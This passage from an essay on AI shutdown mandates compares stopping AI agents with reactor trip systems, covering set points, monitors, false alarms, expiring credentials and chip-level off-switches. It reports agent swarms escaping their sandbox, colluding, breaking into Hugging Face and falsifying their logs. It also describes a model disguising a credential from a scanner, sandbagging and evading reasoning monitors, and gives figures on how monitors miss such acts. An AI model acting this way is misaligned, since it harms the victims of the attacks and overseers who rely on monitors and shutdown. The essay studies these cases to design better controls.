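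A customer whose agent is placing unwanted orders can often stop it without help by revoking its purchasing credentials. If the agent has copied those credentials to another machine, or started a second harness there, stopping it may take all three companies. The law does little to prepare them for this. Perez describes the EU AI Act's arrangement as a chain of notifications in which nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. A business that puts its own name on a high-risk system can also become its legal provider while another company still runs the model, so the duty to act may pass to the company less able to act. The Act requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on technical access, but not on their obligations to each other in a shutdown.

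Voluntary cooperation is a weak substitute. Perez gives the example of the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, domain registries and internet service providers worked together to contain it, but a participant later said the group couldn't force its members to do anything because they would quit.

### What a mandate could require, and the cost

A law could require at least one stop path that works without the model's cooperation. The agent would have no permission to alter that path and no access to the accounts that control it. The path would also have to verify who is giving the order, so that an impersonator could not use it. A regulator could test the path by having the company stop an agent, assuming that the model ignores every instruction and the harness does not respond.

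Existing texts only partly address whether the off-switch must be separate. A recital to the EU AI Act refers to "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", but recitals explain a law and do not impose duties of their own. H.R. 9917 lists four capabilities a company must have, but none requires the means of stopping the system to be separate from it.

Perez wants a binding interruption plan before deployment, covering every company whose cooperation a stop would need. For physical equipment that an agent operates, he also proposes a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without a password. His evidence gives some support to a duty to build the capacity to stop. He had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element in incidents involving agentic systems and in incidents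 of physical harm was mostly the technical means rather than the legal authority.

Minogue's staff paper estimated that the reactor changes would cost $3.5 million to $5.5 million per plant, or about $525 million across the industry. An AI stop path needs less new equipment, because companies can already revoke credentials and shut down servers. The larger costs would be separate administrators, on-call staff and regular drills. A small business that rents both its model and its harness would have to buy the separate path from a supplier. The path would also give attackers another target, as safety controllers have in industrial plants.

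The biggest drawback could be the interruption to other users, because stopping a group of inference servers to halt one agent cuts off everyone else who depends on them. A mandate should therefore require the separate shutdown path to act first on the agent's credentials or on the server that runs its harness, where an operator can often stop a single agent. If that failed, the operator could stop the shared servers or cut their power.

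## Can dangerous AI states be defined as trip conditions?

A separate shutdown path needs a trigger, which in a plant is usually a measurement crossing a set point. A good trip variable has four properties. Instruments can measure it continuously. It changes before the harm happens. It is causally connected to the harm, so the harm seldom happens without that change. Its normal values are far enough from its dangerous ones to leave time to respond. Reactor temperature has all four properties. Smoke over the building would be easy to detect and closely connected with an explosion, but it would appear too late.

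### Deriving a set point

Suppose the reactor's contents must not go above 200 °C, roughly where T2's second reaction began. After the cooling fails, the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute. The shutdown takes five minutes from detection to effect, and the sensor may read 3 °C too low. During those five minutes the temperature climbs another 10 °C, so the trip must come while the true temperature is no higher than 190 °C. The sensor might then show only 187 °C, so the set point must lie at or below that:

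set point ≤ limit − (rate of rise × response time) − sensor error

200 − (2 × 5) − 3 = 187 °C

With these figures, the 190 °C trip on the imaginary reactor would come too late unless the response took three and a half minutes or less. A runaway also accelerates, so the designer has to use the fastest temperature rise the vessel could reach during the response.

The set point must also be above the normal operating temperature. If the response takes 12 minutes, the formula gives a set point of 173 °C, but the reactor normally runs at 175 °C, so it would trip before reaching its working temperature. The designer would need faster valves or a different variable to monitor.

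Some AI variables have all the quantities needed to calculate a set point. Suppose the company can afford to lose $10,000 to the agent that orders its cooling valves. The agent can spend at most $500 a minute, revoking its credentials takes four minutes, and the payment records may miss up to $1,000. The set point is then $7,000. But this trip would miss an agent that emails the customer database to a stranger, because doing so spends nothing, and it could block a legitimate $8,000 order for a large pump. For a data leak or sabotage, the company can measure its own response time, but it usually has no agreed limit, doesn't know how fast an agent approaches one, and has only a rough idea of how often its monitor errs.

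| Candidate | Continuous measurement? | Does it move before the harm? | Connection to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network destinations, credential use, spending, number of spawned agents | Yes | Usually | Loose |
| Sequence of actions | Yes, though a classifier has to interpret it | Often, by a few steps | Closer, with errors |
| The model's written reasoning | Only if the model writes it out and the monitor can read it | Often | Close, if the reasoning is candid |
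| Capability test scores | No, only when someone runs the tests | Yes, perhaps by months | Shows what a model could do |
| Deaths or financial damage | Often only after an investigation | No | It is the harm |
| Sabotage of a shutdown order | Only once someone gives the order | Sometimes | Close, but the stop has already failed |

### What the harness can count

Access variables are the easiest to measure because the harness and the accounts already record them. Some would have changed early in the Hugging Face attack. Perez notes that the agents, which were not meant to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up. A limit of zero messages would have tripped at the first one, if somebody had been watching that channel. In a system whose agents are meant to cooperate, the same count would not show whether anything was wrong.

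An indirect variable can also respond late. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed that AI developers set thresholds in advance for restricting a model, and consider automating the response where the threshold is clear, as is done in reactors. In one of its invented cases, a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power, which makes about 15 per cent of its responses irrelevant. An automatic limit cuts off most users when 3 per cent of responses are unsatisfactory, but only a tenth of the bad responses reach a person who could mark them as such. If the 3 per cent refers to all responses, complaints reach 1.5 per cent at most at that point, and the limit is not triggered until the fault has doubled, about an hour later. A model that stole computing power without making its responses worse would never trigger the limit.

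### Reading a sequence of actions

A series of actions that each look harmless can together cause harm. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer emails, saves them to a file and then sends its team a summary that includes the raw data. The paper's monitor keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules convert this record into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For instance, an agent that has seen sensitive data and then makes an irreversible network request reaches the violated level.

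To learn how agents move between levels, the researchers ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model 357 times across 40 simulated tasks. At each step, an agent at the mild level had a 13 per cent chance of going straight to a violation, a 13 per cent chance of moving to elevated and a 74 per cent chance of staying at mild. Chaining these step-by-step probabilities gives an agent at the mild level about a 24 per cent chance of a violation within two steps and about 46 per cent within five. The monitor intervenes when this forecast crosses a threshold, which works like a set point for probability instead of temperature. It uses separate forecasts for each type of task, because the chance of a violation within five steps of the mild level was 85 per cent in communication tasks and below 5 per cent in programming.

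On 72 runs held back for testing, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 violations (94.7 per cent), on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. It wrongly flagged four of the 34 safe runs (11.8 per cent). A language model that judged each action separately caught 53 per cent of violations and flagged 38 per cent of safe runs. A warning of 3.7 steps may last only seconds, but a harness can hold the next action while a monitor checks it, which a plant cannot do with a chemical reaction.

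The type of task predicts violations nearly as well as the monitor does, which weakens the result. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only six of the other 157 runs did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without watching the agent, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97 per cent) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12 per cent). Dhodapkar and Pishori did not compare their monitor with such a rule. They acknowledge that their labels depend on which tools an agent used, so an agent that removed the private data before sending its email could still count as a violator.

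OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar monitoring in practice. Some OpenAI staff had access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, which limits what it can reach, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions asked. In another case, it disguised a credential so that an automated scanner would not recognise it.

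OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user decides whether to continue. When the company replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity. It gave no detection or false-alarm rate. The replay also used the kind of failures that had prompted the safeguards, so it is weak evidence about new kinds of failure.

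### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's chain of thought can reveal a plan before the model acts on it, so it should make an excellent trip variable, but the signal is getting weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model it released in September, compares monitors that saw only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. Astra's reasoning gave monitors less evidence than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less of it. Monitors that saw both also generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. Monitors that saw only actions did better, though partly because Astra was worse at hiding a forbidden task.

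OpenAI also tested whether models could control how they write their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed such instructions 61 per cent of the time, Sol 16 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 2 per cent. A model with that much control might also choose what a monitor sees. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack until OpenAI told Astra it was being monitored. The monitor then caught a substantially smaller share, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every attack.

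OpenAI stresses that most of its worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that this kind of monitoring is unlikely to still work in a year. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm that other companies might extend Astra's design until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. A law that named the chain of thought as a trip variable would need such a standard, because otherwise a developer could remove the sensor by changing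 the design of its next model.

### Thresholds that come too early or too late

AI developers' safety frameworks contain a different kind of threshold. OpenAI rates its models High or Critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, based on tests it runs mainly before release. In one test, a model predicts how mutations affect a human protein. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts and treats a score of 0.60 out of 1 as a possible sign of Critical capability. Astra scored 0.40.

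The score describes what a model could do for somebody, not what it is doing now, so it does not work as a set point. It is more like knowing that T2's mixture could run away above 199 °C, which helps a designer decide what protection to fit. OpenAI uses its ratings in much the same way. When it concluded that Astra might reach Critical in cybersecurity, it paused work that did not meet stronger safeguards, and it later released the model with new safeguards.

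Scores can also go out of date. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people keep finding ways to make a model more capable after release, for example by connecting it to new tools. A company could test more often, but the tests would still measure the model's abilities, not whether someone is misusing them in a particular session.

The triggers in H.R. 9917 mostly err in the other direction. A threshold of ten deaths or $100 million of damage puts the set point at the limit itself, which works only if the response is instant and the measurement is exact. A shutdown at that point could still help if the ten deaths were the first of thousands. Sabotage of a shutdown order can be an earlier sign, but it appears only after someone has tried to stop the system. The bill's optional graduated measures respond to "credible risk", which comes before the harm but has no unit of measurement.

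Perez calls the evidence that justifies a stop "epistemic triggers" and argues that regulators have to choose it deliberately. The June order against Anthropic shows what can happen if they don't. Anthropic replied that the bypass the government cited was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Neither side could settle the dispute by pointing to a measurement, because there was no agreed threshold.

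### A thousand false trips a day

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false trips when danger is rare. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of them dangerous. Its monitor detects 99 per cent of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others:

true trips: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false trips: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

About one trip in a hundred is genuine. Perfect detection would add only one genuine trip every ten days. For half of all trips to be genuine, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001 per cent.

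The SafetyDrift test does not show this problem because more than half of its runs ended in a violation, so 36 of the monitor's 40 flags were correct. If violations were rare, a monitor with the same error rates checking a million sessions a day would raise about 118,000 false flags and nine or ten true ones.

How much this matters depends on what a trip stops. A large company could pause one session in a thousand for a ten-minute human review. At about a thousand pauses a day, that would take about 170 hours of work, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. The company could not shut down a whole model that often. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real one will also start to expect false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues warn of this "alert fatigue" and suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown.

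OpenAI's data on Astra show how the choice of trip threshold affects the number of interruptions. The company had Astra redo the last turn of 54,218 past internal coding tasks in simulation, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. A trip at severity 1 would have interrupted about one task in seven. A trip at severity 3, which includes disabling monitoring or deleting data without approval, would have interrupted about one in 1,600. No task was rated 4, the level for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has seen that rating only in false alarms and artificial tests, so nobody knows how often the monitor would catch a real case.

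A coordinated failure would be easier to spot than a lone one. If false alarms arrive independently at about 1,000 a day, the daily total typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000. If 700 agents joined an attack, as happened with Hugging Face, they would add almost 700 flags at the same 99 per cent detection rate. A company could therefore set a second trip on the total number of flags, with a more drastic response. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, for instance after a software update, so this trip would need a wider margin than the calculation suggests.

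### Limits on actions in place of a definition of danger

A reactor trip also works without identifying danger. It stops the process when it leaves the range that the designers know is safe, even though at 187 °C the cooling might be about to recover. Nobody has to prove that an explosion would have followed.

Operators could treat agents the same way. The valve-buying agent might have three approved suppliers, a budget, one credential and no permission to start other agents. The harness would block any attempt to exceed these limits and count it as a trip. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) supports this approach. In its tests, several models refused a malicious request in words but later began carrying it out. The paper attributes this to a lack of "enforced invariants", rules that hold at every step whatever the model proposes. One such rule could end the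 session as soon as the model refuses.

Clear limits seem to help even when nothing enforces them. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be open by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so the figures may not hold outside these tests. The two attacks in the second group are a reason to enforce the limit in the harness as well as state it in the instructions.

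The approach works less well as an agent's job gets broader. A programming agent may need to run code, use the network and hold several credentials, and limits that allow all of this rule out very little. Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination, as with the customer emails. An operator can forbid particular combinations, such as sending anything outside the company after reading customer data, but only those that somebody has thought of.

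A more basic objection is that the worst states may have no known signature. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 85 to 69 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the questions Astra had failed on purpose. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this covertly. Giving a wrong answer is a permitted action, and it looks the same whether the model could not find the right answer or withheld it.

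Plants face unknown hazards too. The staff in Louisville did not know that their sugar could decompose so violently, but the temperature and pressure still rose, and a trip at the reactor's safe operating limits would not have required them to understand the chemistry. Some unknown AI hazards would show up in a similar way, because an agent that needs money, credentials, computing power or access to other machines for any reason has to cross a limit to get them. For these hazards, a mandate could reasonably require operators to declare limits and show how they calculated the set points. A model that quietly gets a safety analysis wrong crosses no limit, so no trip would catch the error, and the people relying on the analysis would have to check the work itself.

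## Should a machine or a human start the shutdown?

The reactor has a temperature alarm, which alerts an operator, and a temperature trip, which closes a valve automatically. Designers choose between them largely based on whether an operator would have time to respond. Detecting the fault, deciding what to do and doing it must together take less than the process safety time, which is the time between the fault and a hazardous event if nothing is done.

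### Two time budgets

Two faults could overheat the imaginary reactor, which normally runs at 175 °C and must stay below 200 °C. A clogged filter would weaken the cooling and raise the temperature by 0.25 °C a minute. A complete loss of cooling water would raise it by 2 °C a minute. The alarm sounds when the sensor shows 185 °C, but the sensor may read 3 °C too low. The inhibitor takes five minutes to work once someone releases it.

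| Minutes | Clogged filter | No cooling water |
|---|---|---|
| Process safety time (175 °C to 200 °C) | 100 | 12.5 |
| Gone before the alarm sounds | 52 | 6.5 |
| Needed for the inhibitor to work | 5 | 5 |
| Left for the operator to notice and decide | 43 | 1 |

An operator can notice the alarm, look for the fault and try a remedy in forty-three minutes, but not in one. The trip at 187 °C meets the one-minute limit because its logic runs almost instantly, but it leaves no margin, and a real designer would add one.

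HSE's assumption that an operator mishandles one alarm in ten holds only if the alarm is clear, the right response is known and there is time to carry it out. A common rule of thumb in process plants is that the operator needs at least ten minutes to respond, and many companies want twenty or more. With less time than that, engineers don't count the operator's response as protection in the safety calculation.

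Nuclear practice is stricter. Britain's nuclear regulator expects automatic systems to deal with any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes. Operators may act sooner, as one did at Salem after about 30 seconds, but the safety case cannot depend on their doing so.

AI agents can cause some harms slowly enough for a person to intervene and others too quickly. The valve-buying agent spends at most $500 a minute and its owner can afford to lose $10,000, so the process safety time is 20 minutes. Revoking its credentials takes four minutes, and the lag in the payment records may use up another two. If an alarm sounds at the first unwanted order, that leaves 14 minutes for somebody on duty to notice and decide. If the same agent emails the customer database to a stranger, the harm is done in one step, so only a check in the harness can act in time.

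### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of an AI system that needed stopping is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using tasks in closed sandboxes with some safeguards switched off. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and they found each other through a shared software repository. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol contributed less.

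Most of the times below (all UTC) come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a file to the repository for the first time | |
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents | In late May, an internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over the repository | On 27 June, on-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
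| 4 July | Overloaded the repository until it failed | On 5 July, staff took it offline and revoked credentials; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again at 00:06 and had a new message board by 16:01 | |
| 10 July | Shared 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials | |
| 11 July | Obtained secrets from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 and ran commands there at 16:07 | |
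| 12 July | Gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers | |
| 13 July | Took their last recorded action in the intrusion at 14:14 | Hugging Face removed them |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, source unknown |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert reached OpenAI at 12:03; staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
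| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, checked part of this account. They work for METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so OpenAI is the only source for when its staff noticed and acted.

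It isn't entirely clear what ended the attack. The IT company noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates Hugging Face's last recovered record of the intruders to 13 July, after its staff had cut network access. But many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why, so part of the swarm may have stopped for reasons unrelated to anyone's attempt to stop it.

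The accounts of detection also differ. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security signals, and says that connecting those signals revealed the break-in. noze, citing the company's later timeline, reports that several defences produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them in time because the alerts were not rated severe enough. Both accounts could be true if the signals were connected late. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

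Tracing the attack to its source took nine days from the first breach, or four from Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

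### There was time to stop it

A person could have started the shutdown in time. More than three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first theft of secrets from Hugging Face. OpenAI had two weeks, counting from the alert of 27 June. Its staff had traced that alert to agents using the repository as a message board and as a route into the network. They had the authority and the technical means to stop the test, but decided they didn't need to. A plausible reason is that the test was designed for hacking, so signs of hacking looked normal.

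Later alerts arrived on 5 July and 19 July. All three dates fell on weekends, when the agents worked as usual but a company's staff generally do not.

The response on 19 July was too slow. The alert came at 12:03, and the first attempt to stop the tests came five hours and 34 minutes later. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents were reading 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems. The alert concerned unusual activity by the repository's accounts, and staff only later connected it to a particular test, so they may not have known at first what to stop.

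OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, but it had not applied them to these tests. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is believable because the agents often described what they were doing quite openly. But OpenAI made the claim in hindsight, and it used the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour.

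An automatic trip could have acted at several points without understanding the agents' plan:

- It could have paused a test as soon as an agent wrote to the repository, which the agents were supposed only to read. The first known case came 82 days before the breach.
- It could have disabled the administrator accounts that agents created on 26 June, because no member of staff had approved them.
- It could have cut the repository's outside connection on 8 July, at the first request to an unapproved site.
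- On Hugging Face's side, it could have isolated a server that began running unexpected commands.

A trip's usefulness would have depended heavily on what it measured. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but the agent went through the repository instead. A trip that counted only the sandbox's own connections would have missed this. No trip could have recovered stolen data or shown Hugging Face who was responsible.

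Requiring a person to approve every action would have been even safer, but far too slow. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions in four and a half days. At one minute each, reviewing them would take 293 hours. On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Counting failed attempts might therefore have given an early warning with much less work.

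### Why people don't press the button

Like OpenAI's on-call staff, airline pilots often let a process continue. They have a clear rule that if an aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable at a set height before landing, they must abandon the approach and go around. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry body, found that they do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Most of the others end in a safe landing, which probably teaches crews that the rule is stricter than it needs to be. The pilots are skilled, know the rule and have the controls in their hands, but they lack a strong reason to abandon a task that seems nearly finished.

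People may not press a stop button even when the hazard is obvious and the button is marked. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and a few tried to help, but none pressed the stop button beside them, which required no permission or expertise. A transit employee eventually pressed it, and the man died ten days later. One case can't show how often this happens, and Perez cites research in which bystanders intervened in nine of ten public conflicts. But people who are willing to help evidently don't always think of the button.

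Automated monitoring can make people less attentive. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence, or to miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a reliable but imperfect aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, these participants missed the event more often than people working without an aid. They also sometimes followed the aid's wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it. A night-shift engineer who waits for an AI monitor to raise the alarm could similarly miss a problem that the monitor does not flag.

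In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms and found the same weakness. He concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that such oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Green studied official decisions in which a person reviews an algorithm's recommendation, so his findings apply less directly to emergencies. But he also proposed that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it, and this requirement would suit an off-switch mandate well.

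### What 1,213 incidents can tell us

Two language models from different laboratories independently classified Perez's incidents of AI harm. He fixed the protocol in advance, which prevents adjusting the categories to suit the results. Of the 1,213 incidents he kept from an initial 1,400 or so, about 80 per cent involved no stop.

This doesn't mean that people fail to stop dangerous AI four times in five, because the collection leaves out many successes. If somebody stops a system before it does harm, there is usually no incident to record. The collection also leaves out harms that nobody noticed. A written account may omit a quiet shutdown, and in some cases no stop could have helped. Two models can also misread the same account in the same way, even if they come from different companies.

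In the cases where a stop was possible but nobody made one, technical means were lacking mainly for agentic systems and physical harms. For informational, economic and societal harms, the missing means were mostly legal or institutional. An automatic trip would do little about a harmful service that nobody has the authority to suspend, and giving more officials the power to stop an agent would achieve little if they had no working means of doing so. These findings are less certain than a count of the stops that took place, because the models' judgments about whether a stop had been possible depended on what could have happened instead.

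The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit this division neatly. On 27 June OpenAI had the authority and the means to start a shutdown but hadn't decided to. An automatic trip is most valuable in that situation because it works without anyone having to be convinced.

### The case against automatic stops

The most familiar objection to automatic shutdown systems is that they stop operations needlessly. A trip that fires too often also gives staff a reason to disable it, which removes the protection it provides.

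AI systems add the possibility of gaming. An agent that can work out a fixed limit may stay just below it, and an attacker may set off the trip on purpose to take a service down. The July agents put great effort into gaming. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions and succeeded, always on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to falsify tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Either way, a trip should take its readings from records that the agent can't edit.

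Human judgement may be no harder to game than an automatic check. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, but an automatic system was scoring their work, so they had little reason to try. The agents also persuaded one another, and a tired employee might respond to similar pressure. One agent hesitated because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, then went ahead when another agent posted an approval and a six-minute deadline.

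The last objection is that a fixed rule can't take account of context. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. A person would have told the victim from the intruder at once, but the safeguards could not, so the company had to use an open-weight model on its own machines. People also lose practice at making such decisions if a machine makes nearly all of them.

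### Stop automatically, restart by hand

Industrial plants usually let either the machine or a person stop the process, but only a person restart it. The operator has a manual stop that works even if the automatic logic has failed, and may use it on suspicion alone. After a shutdown, someone has to find out what happened before resetting the system.

As when several companies share control of a stop, much depends on whether either party can act alone. Suppose an automatic monitor misses one dangerous event in 20 and a person misses one in ten. If either can stop the agent alone, and their failures are independent, they both miss only one event in 200. If the monitor can only call the person, who must then agree, the chain fails about one time in seven:

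1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 0.145

OpenAI's new procedure lies between the two. For the most severe alerts, the monitor pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that applied in June. The activity behind the 27 June alert was real, so staff could not easily have dismissed the alert as false. The company is also working on ending tests automatically if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

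Thirty minutes would have been fast enough on 19 July. Staff would have paused the tests about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets, provided they knew which tests to pause. Thirty minutes is too slow for the valve-buying agent, which could spend $15,000 in that time, and far too slow for a leak that takes one message. OpenAI would have to set a separate time limit for each hazard, as plants do, and automate the stop wherever its staff could not reliably meet the limit.

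Leaving the restart to people also has a weakness, because they may restart a system without knowing why it stopped. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, two days after it took the repository offline, and the agents were back on the internet just after midnight. Staff had fixed the faults they knew about, but the leaders handling the incident did not understand the significance of the message board, which another team had seen in May. Human control of the restart adds little protection in such cases, so a mandate would also need to set conditions for restarting.

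H.R. 9917 requires companies to be able to stop their systems, but it does not require any stop to begin automatically. A company with a working switch could therefore comply even if its on-call engineer decides not to use it. DHS could close that gap by requiring companies to time their staff in unannounced drills, including at weekends, and to install an automatic stop for every hazard that develops faster than the staff responded.

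## Should an AI system stop when its permission or signal is lost?

An automatic stop can fail without anyone noticing until they need it, for example because a wire comes loose or a monitoring server crashes. Plant engineers usually deal with this by designing the system to stop when it loses the signal.

### The valve that closes when the power fails

The trip logic sends a continuous signal that keeps the reactor's spring-loaded feed valve open, and it stops the signal at the set point. The signal also stops if someone cuts the wire or the logic unit loses power, and the valve closes. The company may lose a batch, but it learns of the fault at once. If the valve needed power to close, a cut wire would leave the reactor running normally without a working trip.

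This default suits the way electrical parts tend to fail. *Energise to trip?*, by Foord and Howard, reproduces figures in which about 90 per cent of relay failures leave the circuit open. In a de-energise-to-trip design, those failures stop the plant, and only about one in ten relay failures could disable the trip. The default helps less with valves, because in the same figures 60 per cent of valve failures are leaks through a closed valve and 20 per cent are valves that stick, and changing the signal prevents neither. The attachments at Salem stuck even though they were meant to act on a loss of voltage.

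Kenexis, a safety consultancy, calls de-energise to trip the most common and preferred design, but offshore platforms usually start their fire-water pumps with a signal that needs power. In Control Global's *Failing safely with shutdown systems* (2005), the engineer Bridget Fitzpatrick explains that this prevents a broken cable from drenching equipment in seawater when there is no fire. Platforms compensate by testing the pumps weekly, fitting spare pumps that start if the first one fails, and letting the crew start each pump by hand. Another engineer, Edward Marszal, adds that the fire code requires continuous monitoring of such circuits, so that staff find and repair a break quickly. He considers the remaining difference in safety between the two designs quite small. A third, Ian Gibson, disagrees, citing an international standard under which the pumps should start automatically if they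 lose their connection to the control room.

### Permissions that run out

An operator can give an AI agent the same default through its credentials. Suppose the valve-buying agent's purchasing credential lasts ten minutes. Before it expires, the harness requests a new one from a separate login service, which issues it only if the owner still authorises the agent. To stop the agent, the owner tells the service to refuse. If the service breaks down, the agent still loses its access when the credential expires.

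The credential's lifetime has to fit within the process safety time. At $500 a minute, the agent could spend $5,000 before a ten-minute credential expired. Its owner can afford to lose $10,000, so the other $5,000 leaves ten minutes to notice the problem, or eight if the payment records lag by two. With a one-hour credential, the agent could spend $30,000 before it expired, so the owner would have to rely on revoking it early.

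A second method uses a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows its sender is still working. The agent's monitor might send one to the harness every ten seconds, with a digital signature and a new number each time so that nobody can replay an old one. If three in a row fail to arrive, the harness blocks all further actions. Because a crashed monitor stops sending heartbeats, this method covers a gap in OpenAI's new procedure, which begins with an alert that a crashed monitor can't raise.

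The heartbeat has to depend on the monitor working. If a simple timer sends the heartbeat, it may continue after the monitor has crashed. The check for the heartbeat also has to run somewhere the agent cannot edit, such as a gateway between the harness and outside services.

Both methods use ordinary software. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI models while they are in use, found that fifteen could build on commercial products that already work at production scale, although their coverage against determined adversaries was uneven.

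### Chips that need a licence

Expiring credentials do not stop a thief who copies a model's weights and runs them on other chips. Some researchers have therefore proposed chips that stop working without a current authorisation. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested this in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), mainly as a way to enforce export controls. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the software built into the hardware.

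A later design, from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Every block works as follows:

1. It generates a random number, which the chip sends to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
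4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie made off the default because a stop signal can't reliably reach a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, and a thief would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them.

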